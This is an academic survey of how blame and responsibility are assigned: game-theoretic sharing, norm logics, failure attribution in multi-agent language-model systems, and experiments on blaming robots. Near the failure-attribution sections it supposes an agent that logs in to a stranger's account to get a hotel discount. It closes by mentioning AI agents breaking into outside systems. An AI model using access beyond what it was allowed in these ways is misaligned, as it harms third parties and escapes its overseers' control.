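When some members are interchangeable, there are fewer values to work out. If all hundred fishermen have the same boats, beliefs and costs, a group's blameworthiness depends only on its size, so there are 101 values. In the committee of seven, six members are interchangeable, so 14 values are enough instead of 128.

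Where people differ, one can average over a random sample of the orders of joining instead of all of them. With 10,000 random orders, the estimate for a fisherman whose true share is 0.01 would usually be within about 0.002 of it, though an error of that size could matter if a fine depends on the estimate. This method requires assessing about a million groups, which is feasible if each assessment is quick. It may not be, because someone has to work out what each group could have achieved and what that would have cost.

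Recent work on sampling seems to have helped more with identifying causes than with dividing blame. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses random sampling to search for causes when the facts are uncertain. For the desert traveller, its results match a full enumeration of the possibilities to within sampling error, though that case is small enough to work through by hand. The method estimates the probability that each enemy caused the death. If investigators thought it 70% likely that the canteen was empty before the traveller could drink, there would be a 70% chance that the second enemy killed him and a 30% chance that the poisoner did. These probabilities concern only which man caused the death, so a court that split the damages 70 to 30 would be making a further decision about what is fair.

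## How can a machine represent responsibility for a norm?

A railway can install barriers to stop people from travelling without a ticket, or it can leave the platform open and fine passengers who are caught without one. Designers of systems of software agents face the same choice. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls enforcement *regimented* if it prevents agents from violating a norm, and *regulated* if it uses sanctions to steer them towards complying.

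Regimentation seems safer, but it also stops agents that have a good reason to break the norm. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of an agent that needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, which a fixed speed limiter would prevent. Regimentation also reduces agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) points out, because it closes off some of the paths they could have taken.

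An agent can be responsible for keeping or breaking a norm only if it is able to break that norm. If a speed limiter prevents every car from speeding, nobody can blame a car for speeding or credit it for keeping to the limit. If the limiter delays a dying passenger, her family can blame whoever installed it. A designer therefore has to describe what agents *can* do separately from what the norm allows.

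In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, a norm comes with a condition, a deadline and a sanction. For example, a passenger who has boarded a train might have to show a ticket by the next stop or pay a fine. One norm can also enforce another. In *Governing Governance*, a guard who meets a passenger refusing to pay the fine should throw him off the train.

### A crash in five states

Yazdanpanah and colleagues model the intersection with the red and blue cars as a *transition system*, which lists the possible states of the situation and the moves between them. There are five states:

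- $q_0$: neither car has entered the intersection;
- $q_1$: the cars have crashed;
- $q_2$: red has crossed and blue is waiting;
- $q_3$: blue has crossed and red is waiting;
- $q_4$: both cars are safely across.

The cars move at the same time, so what happens next depends on their *joint action*. From $q_0$, the possibilities are:

| Blue | Red | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | $q_0$ |
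| Stop | Forward | $q_2$ |
| Forward | Stop | $q_3$ |
| Forward | Forward | $q_1$ |

Once one car has crossed, only the other car's action matters. In $q_2$, for example, blue reaches $q_4$ by going forward and stays in $q_2$ by stopping.

To add the norm against crashing that the original scene lacks, we can pair the forbidden state with a penalty, $n = (q_1, \xi)$, where $\xi$ might be 100,000 dollars. Write $q' \sim_i q$ if agent $i$ can't tell state $q'$ from state $q$. Agent $i$ is then sanctionable for a crash if the cars have reached $q_1$ and, at some earlier state $q$, the agent had a strategy $s_i$ such that

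$$\text{for every } q' \sim_i q,\ \text{following } s_i \text{ from } q' \text{ avoids } q_1 \text{ whatever the others do}$$

With full knowledge, the cars can tell every state apart. They can reach $q_1$ only if both go forward from $q_0$, and either could have prevented that by stopping for as long as it needed to, so both are sanctionable. This doesn't settle whether each car owes the full penalty or they share it. Sharing it requires a rule for dividing it, such as the Shapley value.

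If blue goes forward and red happens to stop, blue gets across and nobody is sanctionable. Blue made the same choice and took the same risk as before, but a norm that forbids only the crash does not cover near misses. To penalise near misses, a city would have to forbid entering the intersection before the other car has stopped.

In the published model, the blue car can't tell $q_0$ from $q_2$ and the red car can't tell $q_0$ from $q_3$. As before, this excuses neither, because stopping is safe either way.

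Ignorance excuses a car if no single action is safe in every state it might be in. We can add a sixth state, $q_5$, in which red is nowhere near but a lorry right behind blue will hit it if it stops. If blue can't tell $q_0$ from $q_5$, stopping might cause a crash and so might going forward.

| What blue can tell | Action that blue knows is safe | Sanctionable for a crash from $q_0$ |
|---|---|---|
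| Exactly which state it is in | Stop | Blue and red |
| That it is in $q_0$ or $q_2$ | Stop | Blue and red |
| That it is in $q_0$ or $q_5$ | None | Red only |

In the last row, stopping would have prevented the crash, but blue had no way of knowing this, so it escapes the sanction. It would escape even if it had overwhelming evidence that no lorry was there, because the model records only which states blue can rule out, not how likely each one is. Yazdanpanah and colleagues add that knowing a strategy should include knowing how likely it is to succeed, which would require probabilities.

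### What the logics can express

A transition system describes one situation, while a logic of responsibility gives rules for reasoning about any situation of a given type. A program can use these rules to derive one verdict about responsibility from another.

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, develop a logic of blame based only on ability. A coalition, meaning any group of agents, is blameable for a statement if the statement is true and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. Their motivating case is a California shooting in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin with a gun belonging to their household. Police arrested the girl's grandfather, whom state law barred from having a gun because of an earlier conviction.

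The game has three possible plays. The grandfather hides the gun and the girl lives, he leaves it out and she lives, or he leaves it out and she dies. Leaving it out didn't guarantee her death, but hiding the gun would have prevented it, so he is blameable. By having the gun at all, he guaranteed that he broke the law on possession. Naumov and Tao treat this as a different kind of responsibility, which earlier logics had already captured.

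They prove that their axioms yield every valid statement in the logic and no invalid ones. Some of the axioms show how little the logic takes into account. *Monotonicity* implies that if a coalition is blameable, so is any larger coalition that contains it, such as the grandfather together with a neighbour who had never heard of the gun. *Fairness* implies that a coalition blameable for an outcome in one play is blameable in every play where that outcome occurs. In the wardrobe case, B and C could have cleared the fire exit together, so the pair is blameable whenever the exit stays blocked, even if C was pushing as hard as possible. This is reasonable for the pair, but we can't infer from it whether C is to blame.

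The logic also has no special way to represent norms. One can write "someone broke the rule" as a statement, but it works like any other statement, such as "someone missed the bus".

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, include much more. "Stit" is short for "seeing to it that". The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that what agent $\alpha$ does guarantees $\varphi$. Further operators express that $\alpha$ knows something ($K_\alpha$) or intends it ($I_\alpha$), and others cover belief and obligation. The logic then distinguishes six forms of responsibility for $\varphi$:

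| | Active (contributing) | Passive (failing to prevent) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $[\alpha]\varphi$ | $\varphi \wedge \neg[\alpha]\neg\varphi$ |
| Informational | $K_\alpha[\alpha]\varphi$ | $\varphi \wedge K_\alpha\neg[\alpha]\neg\varphi$ |
| Motivational | $I_\alpha[\alpha]\varphi$ | $\varphi \wedge I_\alpha\neg[\alpha]\neg\varphi$ |

Neither car actively caused the crash in this sense, because the other could still have stopped. Each is passively responsible, since the crash happened and neither car guaranteed that it wouldn't. Taken alone, though, the passive causal formula adds almost nothing to $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is true, nobody can have guaranteed that it was false, so the formula holds for everyone, including a pedestrian in another city.

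Obligations narrow this down. The logic gives each *history*, or complete course of events, a number for how good it is. An agent ought to see to $\varphi$ if all of its best actions guarantee $\varphi$. The distant pedestrian can't guarantee that the cars won't crash, so she has no obligation to prevent the crash and bears no blame. The requirement that an agent could have done otherwise therefore comes from the obligation, not from the definition of passive responsibility.

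Which action is best depends on the information used to judge it. The *objective* obligation depends on the real situation, the *subjective* one on all the situations the agent can't tell apart, and the *doxastic* one on what the agent believes is likely. Suppose a crash is worth −100, getting across 1 and waiting 0. If blue thinks red is equally likely to go or stop, going forward has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$, so blue ought to stop. If blue is 99.5% sure that red will stop, the expected value is $0.995 - 0.5 = 0.495$, and by the doxastic standard blue ought to go. If that confidence was unfounded, the logic can express that blue met its doxastic obligation by going but violated one of the others.

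Ramírez Abarca and Broersen then define four degrees of blame for an agent that failed to see to what it ought to have done. The degree is lowest if the agent neither knew that it was failing nor intended to fail. It is higher if the agent intended the failure without knowing of it, higher again if it knew but didn't intend it, and highest if it both knew and intended it. A car that drives on to meet a deadline, knowing that it isn't ruling out a crash but not intending to allow one, gets the second-highest degree. A car that does the same with less concern for the people in the other car gets the same degree, because the logic represents what an agent intends but not how much it cares.

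None of these models includes agents' preferences, as a comparison with the cost-based account of group blame shows:

| Model | Knowledge or belief | Norms or obligations | Intention | Agents' own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection model | States an agent can't tell apart | Forbidden states with sanctions | No | No |
| Naumov and Tao | No | No | No | No |
| Ramírez Abarca and Broersen | Both | Obligations based on the value of histories | Yes | No |
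| Friedenberg and Halpern | Probabilities | No | No | Yes, as costs |

The stit logic assigns each history one number, which resembles a preference but is the same for every agent. An impatient driver and a patient one therefore have the same obligations if they have the same options and beliefs. That is the right result for Alice's safety, but it means the logic can't represent a norm that burdens one person more than another.

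### When there are several norms to keep

The intersection model becomes harder to apply once there is more than one norm. Suppose a second norm forbids a car to go on waiting after the other has crossed. Blue still can't tell $q_0$ from $q_2$. It can guarantee keeping the norm against crashing by always stopping, or the norm against waiting by always going forward, but it can't guarantee keeping both. If we judge each norm separately, blue is sanctionable for waiting in $q_2$ because it had a strategy that would have kept the norm against waiting, even though following that strategy would have meant risking a crash.

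In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) study this kind of problem using the example of a robot, Anna, that cleans a shopping centre. Her five jobs are watering the plants, emptying the bins, cleaning the windows, collecting litter and sweeping the floor. A customer, Ben, can help or get in her way, for example by standing in front of a bin. Each job counts as a value, though a value could also be a norm such as "the cars never crash".

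Anna is *passively responsible* for a job left undone if she could have got it done by acting differently while Ben acted as he did. This is weaker than the requirement in the intersection model, where an agent needs a strategy that works whatever the others do.

Suppose Anna does nothing all afternoon. How much she is responsible for depends on what else she could have done:

| What Anna could have done instead | Responsible for, judging each job separately | Responsible for, judging the jobs together |
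|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | Plants | Plants |
| Water the plants or empty the bins, but not both | Plants and bins | Either one, but not both |
| Water the plants, empty the bins or do both | Plants and bins | Plants and bins |

Judging each failure separately gives the same result in the second and third situations, although Anna could have done two jobs in the third and only one in the second. Parker and colleagues therefore require *consistency*. An agent can be responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative strategy would have avoided all of them.

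They also require *completeness*, which means that a judgement must include what the agent achieved. Suppose Anna cleans the windows when she could have watered the plants and emptied the bins instead. On another day she could have done those same two jobs but does nothing. She left both jobs undone on both days, but a judgement of the first day must also weigh the clean windows against this.

Both requirements follow from a simple definition. Let $S(H)$ list every value that a course of events $H$ satisfies and every value that it violates. If $H$ is what happened and $H'$ is what would have happened under an alternative strategy, then the agent is responsible, relative to that alternative, for

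$$X = S(H) \setminus S(H')$$

which is everything that is true of $H$ but not of $H'$. On the day of the windows, $X$ contains the dry plants, the full bins and the clean windows. To compare two such sets, Parker and colleagues sort the values into priority levels. At the most important level, they count the values satisfied and subtract those violated, and they consider a lower level only to break a tie. As in value-based argumentation, no amount of success at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one. In Anna's case all five jobs are on the same level, so only the count matters.

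### Excuses, and choosing with blame in mind

Anna often has to choose before she knows where Ben will stand. If she heads for the bins and finds him in the way, it seems unfair to blame her for not choosing the windows, which would have been free.

Parker and colleagues allow her an excuse for choosing one strategy over another if there is *something* Ben might have done that would have made her choice the better one. If she has no such excuse, her responsibility is *inexcusable*. They considered a stricter rule, on which the advantage she might have gained must be at least as large as the one she missed. But this rule can lead in circles, as the number of jobs done under three plans shows:

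| | Ben does X | Ben does Y | Ben does Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If Anna follows plan 2 and Ben does X, she does three fewer jobs than she would have under plan 1. Plan 2 could have gained her at most two jobs over plan 1, so she has no excuse and should have preferred plan 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer plan 2 to plan 3, and plan 3 to plan 1.

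The weaker rule avoids the circularity but excuses far too much in the intersection example. Suppose blue and red both go forward and crash. If red had stopped, blue would have been on time by going forward and late by stopping. Since red might have stopped, which would have made going forward the better choice for blue, the weaker rule excuses blue for the crash, even if avoiding crashes ranks above punctuality. The stricter rule would reject this excuse, because being on time is a smaller gain than avoiding a crash.

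The theory does better as a guide to what an agent should do. Before acting, an agent can work out the worst responsibility that each of its strategies might bring, and choose a strategy that keeps this as small as possible. Parker and colleagues prove that two familiar ideas from decision theory tell it how:

- a strategy minimises passive responsibility exactly if it minimises *regret*, the largest amount by which it might fall short of the best the agent could have done given what the others did;
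- a strategy minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly if it is *non-dominated*, meaning that no other strategy is always at least as good and sometimes better.

They also prove that some strategy always does both. Suppose Anna has three plans, with these numbers of jobs done:

| Plan | Ben stands by the bins | Ben stands by the windows | Largest shortfall | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins first | 1 | 4 | 2 | No |
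| Windows first | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Plants only | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

She has no excuse for watering only the plants, since starting with the windows is better wherever Ben stands. The other two plans are excusable, but she should start with the windows because that plan has the smaller shortfall. By the same method, blue should stop, because the worst it can then regret is being late, whereas it might regret a crash if it goes forward. Parker and colleagues want agents to minimise both kinds of responsibility, which makes up for much of how easily their account excuses agents.

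Minimising the worst case doesn't help when some possibilities are very unlikely. If Ben stands by the bins on one day in a hundred, starting with the bins gets 3.97 jobs done on average, compared with 3 for starting with the windows. The model still recommends the windows, because it contains no information about what Ben is likely to do. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, minimising the worst case isn't always best.

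One practical advantage of the approach is that Anna's designers can explain her choices in words. A system that uses numbers might report a regret of 0.4 for one plan and 0.8 for another. Anna's designers could say that both plans risk leaving the plants dry, but that one at least gets the bins emptied.

### Agents that can give an account

An explanation of this sort is useful only if somebody can ask for it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents to practise answerability by explaining their own conduct and demanding explanations from others. They call this "accountability", but scholars disagree widely about what that word means. A review cited in the paper found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone.

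Drawing on research into public administration, they divide the process into three phases. An agent first gives an account of what it did. The agent or person who asked for the account then questions the first agent and listens to its defence, and finally reaches a judgement. The judgement may bring a sanction or other remedies, such as correcting the error, paying compensation or changing procedures to prevent a repeat.

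The paper's main example is an imaginary earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to another robot that is rescuing casualties. The supply robot's new route leads to an obstacle that isn't on the map, so the supplies arrive hours late and injured people get worse. The human operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new map. The robot replies that a norm allows it to request a mapping flight only for a high-priority mission whose map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old.

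The robot did what its norm required, so it committed no violation under the formal definition of sanctionability. In Cranefield and Oren's story, the operator concludes that the norm was at fault and lowers the limit from a day to an hour. She also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later several drones break down, and her supervisor calls her to account for not consulting a technician. Asking for reasons can therefore reveal a bad norm that a search for violations would miss, though the remedy may also be bad.

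Cranefield and Oren haven't built such a system, and most of their article sets out the difficulties. An agent has to decide in advance which information to record, without knowing what anyone will ask. It can't hand over everything, because a human operator wouldn't be able to read it all. Others have to decide when an account is worth demanding. If a taxi driver says that a journey will take 20 to 30 minutes and it takes 25, nobody has grounds for complaint, although a faster route may have existed. At 31 minutes the passenger might have grounds, but complaining would hardly be worth the trouble unless she missed her flight. Agents would also need some notion of best practice, or they could blame every failure on bad luck.

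They suggest that large language models could advise on the debate, the judgement and the choice of remedy, because their training text contains many examples of people holding each other to account. They recommend testing the models on these tasks, partly because the models sometimes make things up.

### Which agent made the system fail?

Researchers have already tested language models on one task that a judge of this kind would need to do. Developers build systems in which several language-model agents work on a problem together. One might search the web while another writes code and a third checks the result. When such a system gives a wrong answer, its developers want to know which agent went wrong, and at which step.

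Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 of these systems in a dataset called Who&When. They define the culprit by a version of the but-for test. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the system failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistaken action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, adjust the later steps accordingly, and call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake was *decisive* if

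$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed these cases until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They gave the models the whole record at once, gave it to them one step at a time, or had them repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On one hand-built system, whose records were longer, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

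Choosing the earliest mistake is convenient, but it also takes a position on who is responsible. If one agent misreads a table and a second agent, whose job is to check the figures, lets the mistake through, only the first agent gets the label, although a manager would probably raise the mistake with both.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether most failures have a single culprit. Three experts examined 289 records, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the marked steps, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one. The experts sometimes had different ideas of good practice. In one example, an analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web before writing any code, while another thinks starting with the code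 was fine.

In and colleagues then asked six models to rank the steps, ran each model three times and compared the results with a ranking by how many experts had marked each step. A score of 1 means a perfect match:

| Type of system | Average length | Random ranking | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 33 steps | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Automatically generated | 8 steps | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Combining answers from models of different companies did slightly better, with scores of up to 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer.

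That is only partly convincing. Their experts' disagreements show that a single right answer is often artificial. But they used newer models and a different measure than Zhang and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the test. A score of 0.44 on the longer records also leaves much room for error. And their experts worked alone, while those who labelled Who&When discussed the doubtful cases. Some disagreements might have disappeared if one expert had pointed out something another had overlooked.

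Better records may help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents TraceElephant, a dataset of 380 runs of three systems, 220 of them failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the failed runs from the two multi-agent systems have an average of 25 steps where the mistake might lie, and the dataset stores what each agent received and produced and how it used its tools. This is a practical answer to Cranefield and Oren's question about what an agent should record, at least for finding mistakes.

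Other researchers have tried to make the search easier. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first uses a separate program to detect unusual parts of a record, then gives these to a language model. Across six existing methods, this improved accuracy by 11.2% in identifying the responsible agent and 7.7% in identifying the responsible step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of models while they read the records. A simple statistical tool could often identify the responsible step from this activity even though the model failed to name it in its answer. They found that using this activity worked better than asking the model.

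All these tests concern failure at a task, which is different from breaking a norm. Suppose a team of agents has to book a cheap hotel room, and one of them gets a discount by logging in to a stranger's account. The booking succeeds, so $Z(\tau) = 0$ and no step counts as a mistake. One could adapt the method by letting $Z(\tau) = 1$ mean that the agents broke a norm. Somebody would then have to state the norm precisely enough for a program to check, and the disagreement about searching the web first suggests that experts would not always state it the same way.

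### What the models take as given

The formal models have the same difficulty. Yazdanpanah and colleagues begin with states that somebody has already labelled as undesirable, and they assume that the norms don't conflict. Labelling is easy enough for a crash, but harder for violations of a norm such as "don't frighten pedestrians", because someone must first decide how close a car may come, and at what speed.

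Parker and colleagues also set aside the questions of where values come from and how to translate them into formulas. They assume that all agents share one ranking of values. The verdict can depend on whether care ranks above safety, as in the case of the taxi driver at the red light, and the designers have to justify that ranking on other grounds.

Because preferences are left out, Anna has to allow for everything Ben could do, however little reason he has to do it. Braham and van Hees, by contrast, consider only what other people might choose given what they want. If Anna knew that Ben had only come in to buy shoes, she could plan around him more sensibly, and some of her excuses would look weaker.

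Preferences also affect whether a norm is fair to the people it governs. A program monitoring the nurse's block of flats could use any of these models to establish that she ran her washing machine after eight, that she knew the rule and that she could have waited. But it could not represent that she would lose a day off by waiting while her neighbours would lose nothing, or that a different rule would have suited everyone nearly as well.

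## How do people blame humans and machines that break norms?

To decide how much to blame the nurse for running her washing machine at half past nine, her neighbours will probably want to know whether she did it on purpose, why, and whether she could have waited. Psychologists and philosophers study such judgements by giving people short stories and asking who caused the outcome, who acted intentionally and how much blame each character deserves. In a typical experiment, two groups read the same story with one detail changed, such as the norm, the motive or whether the agent is a person or a robot.

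### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Some participants, chosen at random, instead read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

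Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally. A second experiment with 42 people had a similar result. In its story, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers there, knowing that this will move them into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

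The chairman wants the same thing in both versions, so his preferences can't explain the difference. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he intends neither side effect, because he would have started the programme even without them. Most participants' use of "intentionally" seems to have depended partly on whether the side effect was bad.

In a later experiment, published in 2007, Knobe separated breaking a norm from doing something bad. In the story, a businessman in Nazi Germany makes a change to raise profits, knowing that as a side effect it will violate or fulfil a racial identification law, depending on the version. Most readers said he violated the law intentionally, but few said he fulfilled it intentionally, although they presumably thought violating it was better. People may therefore respond to a norm that is in force in the story even if they reject it themselves.

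Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered a rival explanation of the first experiment in 2004. They argued that participants call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. That is plausible for the chairman, but it fits the Nazi law case less well, since few readers would worry about seeming to excuse someone for breaking such a law.

### The professor and the pens

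In a story from *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not, and she has repeatedly reminded everyone of this by email. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor caused her problem than that the assistant did.

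Yet both did the same thing, and the receptionist would have had a pen if either had left one. They are therefore equal causes of her problem under the but-for test.

One explanation is that norms affect which alternatives people consider. When something goes wrong, people tend to imagine what would have happened if everyone had behaved properly. They easily think "if only the professor had left the pens alone", but have less reason to imagine the assistant doing without one. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe defended this view in 2009 with a case about a machine that short-circuits if two wires touch the battery at once, when only one of them is meant to touch it. People tended to name the other wire as the cause, even though they presumably did not blame it.

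In 2017, Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe found further evidence by comparing stories in which an outcome needed two people's actions with stories in which either action was enough. The person who broke a norm seemed more of a cause in the first kind of story but *less* of one in the second. The second result makes sense if people imagine the norm-breaker behaving properly, since the outcome would still have happened. It is hard to explain if they are just looking to blame the norm-breaker.

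The other explanation is that people first want to blame someone and then exaggerate that person's causal role. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, participants read about a young man who sped home and crashed. Some read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and others that he wanted to hide cocaine. The second group rated him as more of a cause of the crash, although his motive made no difference to how the cars collided. It seems strained to defend the first explanation by saying that people more readily imagine the man with the cocaine not making the trip, since he broke the same speed limit in both versions.

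Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann found in 2016 that breaking a norm had much less effect on causal ratings if the agent didn't know about the violation. Ignorance often excuses people from blame, so this also suggests that blame influenced the ratings.

In a 2010 article, Knobe describes a version of this view on which people try to judge causes as a scientist would, but other factors interfere. *Two types of typicality* instead holds that participants make no mistake. When people say that an *agent* caused something, they usually mean roughly that the agent is responsible for it. The participants would then be right that the professor "caused" the problem, because he was the one who shouldn't have taken a pen.

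The wire case suggests that blame isn't the whole explanation, and the cocaine case suggests the same of imagined alternatives. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that judgements of blame and cause may influence each other repeatedly, with imagined alternatives affecting both. If so, when an investigator asks witnesses what caused an accident, their answers may already reflect their opinions about who broke a rule.

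### From a broken norm to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe the order in which people usually consider the facts. Someone first notices that an event violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If so, the next question is whether the agent did so intentionally. The answer determines what people ask about next:

- if the act was intentional, they consider the agent's *reasons*, which may justify it or make it worse;
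- if it was unintentional, they consider whether the agent *should* have prevented the event and whether the agent *could* have.

If the nurse started her machine on purpose, her neighbours will ask whether she needed a clean uniform for the morning or wanted to annoy the man downstairs. If a faulty timer started it, they will ask whether she should have checked the timer and whether she could have noticed the fault.

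Malle and his co-authors call this the *path model* and tested it in several ways. In one experiment, participants read about norm violations and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked about causes first, then intention, then reasons. For unintentional events, they often asked whether the agent could have prevented the outcome, though they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. Other participants accepted or rejected information the experimenters offered, and their preferences followed the same order even when they had only two seconds to decide.

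Another experiment measured how quickly people revise their judgements. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident. They took longer to revise their blame after learning his reasons, which imply that he did it on purpose, than after learning how he could have prevented it. This fits the model, because learning his reasons meant they had to reconsider whether the act was intentional.

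Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, provide a test by a different group. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI. Participants said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it, and then divided the fault between the parties. In 84% of 381 pairs, the party that the path model ranked higher received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58% if the shares were randomly shuffled. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten percentage points in only 37% of 287 pairs, compared with 27% after shuffling. The model therefore predicts which party gets more blame much better than it predicts how much each party gets.

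Preferences affect blame mainly through judgments about intentional action. When people decide whether someone brought about an outcome intentionally, they consider whether the person wanted it, along with the person's beliefs, intention, skill and awareness. If they decide it was intentional, they then assess the person's reasons, including desires. Selfish or vengeful aims increase blame, while a wish to serve a greater good reduces it. Observers judge which desires are good reasons partly by their own values, so two neighbours could agree about what the nurse wanted and still disagree about how much to blame her.

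In the model, blame for an unintentional act depends on the agent's duties and abilities but not on how much the agent minded the outcome. This makes Knobe's chairman difficult to place. He had no desire to harm the environment, so his act seems to lack one of the ingredients of intentional harm, but most people called it intentional. Malle and colleagues' examples of how people justify blame also include a remark that the chairman did not really care about the environment. Indifference therefore seems to matter to people, as the quality-of-will view predicts. Knobe's two experiments can't show how much it matters, because the agents are just as indifferent when they help as when they harm. Testing this would require comparing the chairman with one who had the same knowledge and went ahead with real regret.

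Malle and his co-authors separate blame from anger more sharply than Strawson's account of resentment does. Someone can be angry about the weather, or angry without knowing why, but a person who publicly blames somebody has to give grounds. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame because unfounded accusations do harm. The path model does not use the word "responsibility", because psychologists have used it to mean causation, duty, intention and blame itself.

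### A robot that lets four people die

Much early research on blaming machines used a dilemma in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save four. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that participants in a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues expected robots, more than humans, to make the sacrifice. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* describes three later studies in which Malle and Scheutz again found that people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, compared American and Japanese participants in two experiments and found that both groups judged robots similarly.

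Some experiments complicate the common interpretation that people judge machines by results and humans more by their intentions. In the eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which had 3,752 participants in total, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it, so they didn't simply want robots to save as many people as possible. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which participants thought an AI deserved more blame than a human for acting in a trolley dilemma, the opposite of what the earlier studies would suggest.

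Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no difference between humans and machines in how much extra blame they received for violating a norm. In their third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which one was the machine.

These results may be compatible. In a dilemma about sacrificing one person, people disagree about what the agent ought to do, and they may expect something different from a robot than from a human. When the norm is clear, people blame both humans and robots more for breaking it. The results would then differ mainly because people apply different norms to machines, and less because they blame machines differently for breaking a norm. An experiment could test this by first asking participants what each agent ought to do.

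### What a robot knows

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), studied whether blame depends on what people think a robot can know. They analysed answers from 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk that it will pollute the groundwater. Participants read about one of three versions of the robot:

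- a simple version with concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health";
- a more advanced version that has those concepts, can use language and forms hypotheses about what people think;
- a third version that also has something like emotions.

In half of the stories many people became ill, and in the other half nobody did.

Participants were much less willing to say that the simple robot knew it was putting people at risk, and they blamed it less. Adding emotions made no significant difference. Participants thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong whichever robot did it, so they could see an action as wrong even when they were reluctant to blame the agent. Whether anyone became ill had no significant effect on how much they blamed the robot, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines only by results.

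Kneer and Stuart conclude that people will blame a robot only if it has some understanding of other minds. Their design can't establish this, because the second robot differs from the simple one in several ways. Having the concept of human health might be enough for people to blame a robot. The simple robot is also puzzling, because in the story it is aware of a risk of pollution but has no concept of pollution.

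They also suggest that people blame a company less when it uses a more sophisticated robot. Participants considered the company less reckless when it used one of the more advanced robots, but the difference in blame narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance ($p = 0.055$).

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more for a machine's mistake if the human merely had the option to take control. This agrees with the path model, since the option makes it seem that the person could have prevented the harm.

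### An AI agent that hacks a bank

In the past two years, researchers have begun to study how people judge systems more like current AI agents, which choose how to reach a goal. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about the hacking of bank accounts. The scenario is realistic, since Nguyen and colleagues mention that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

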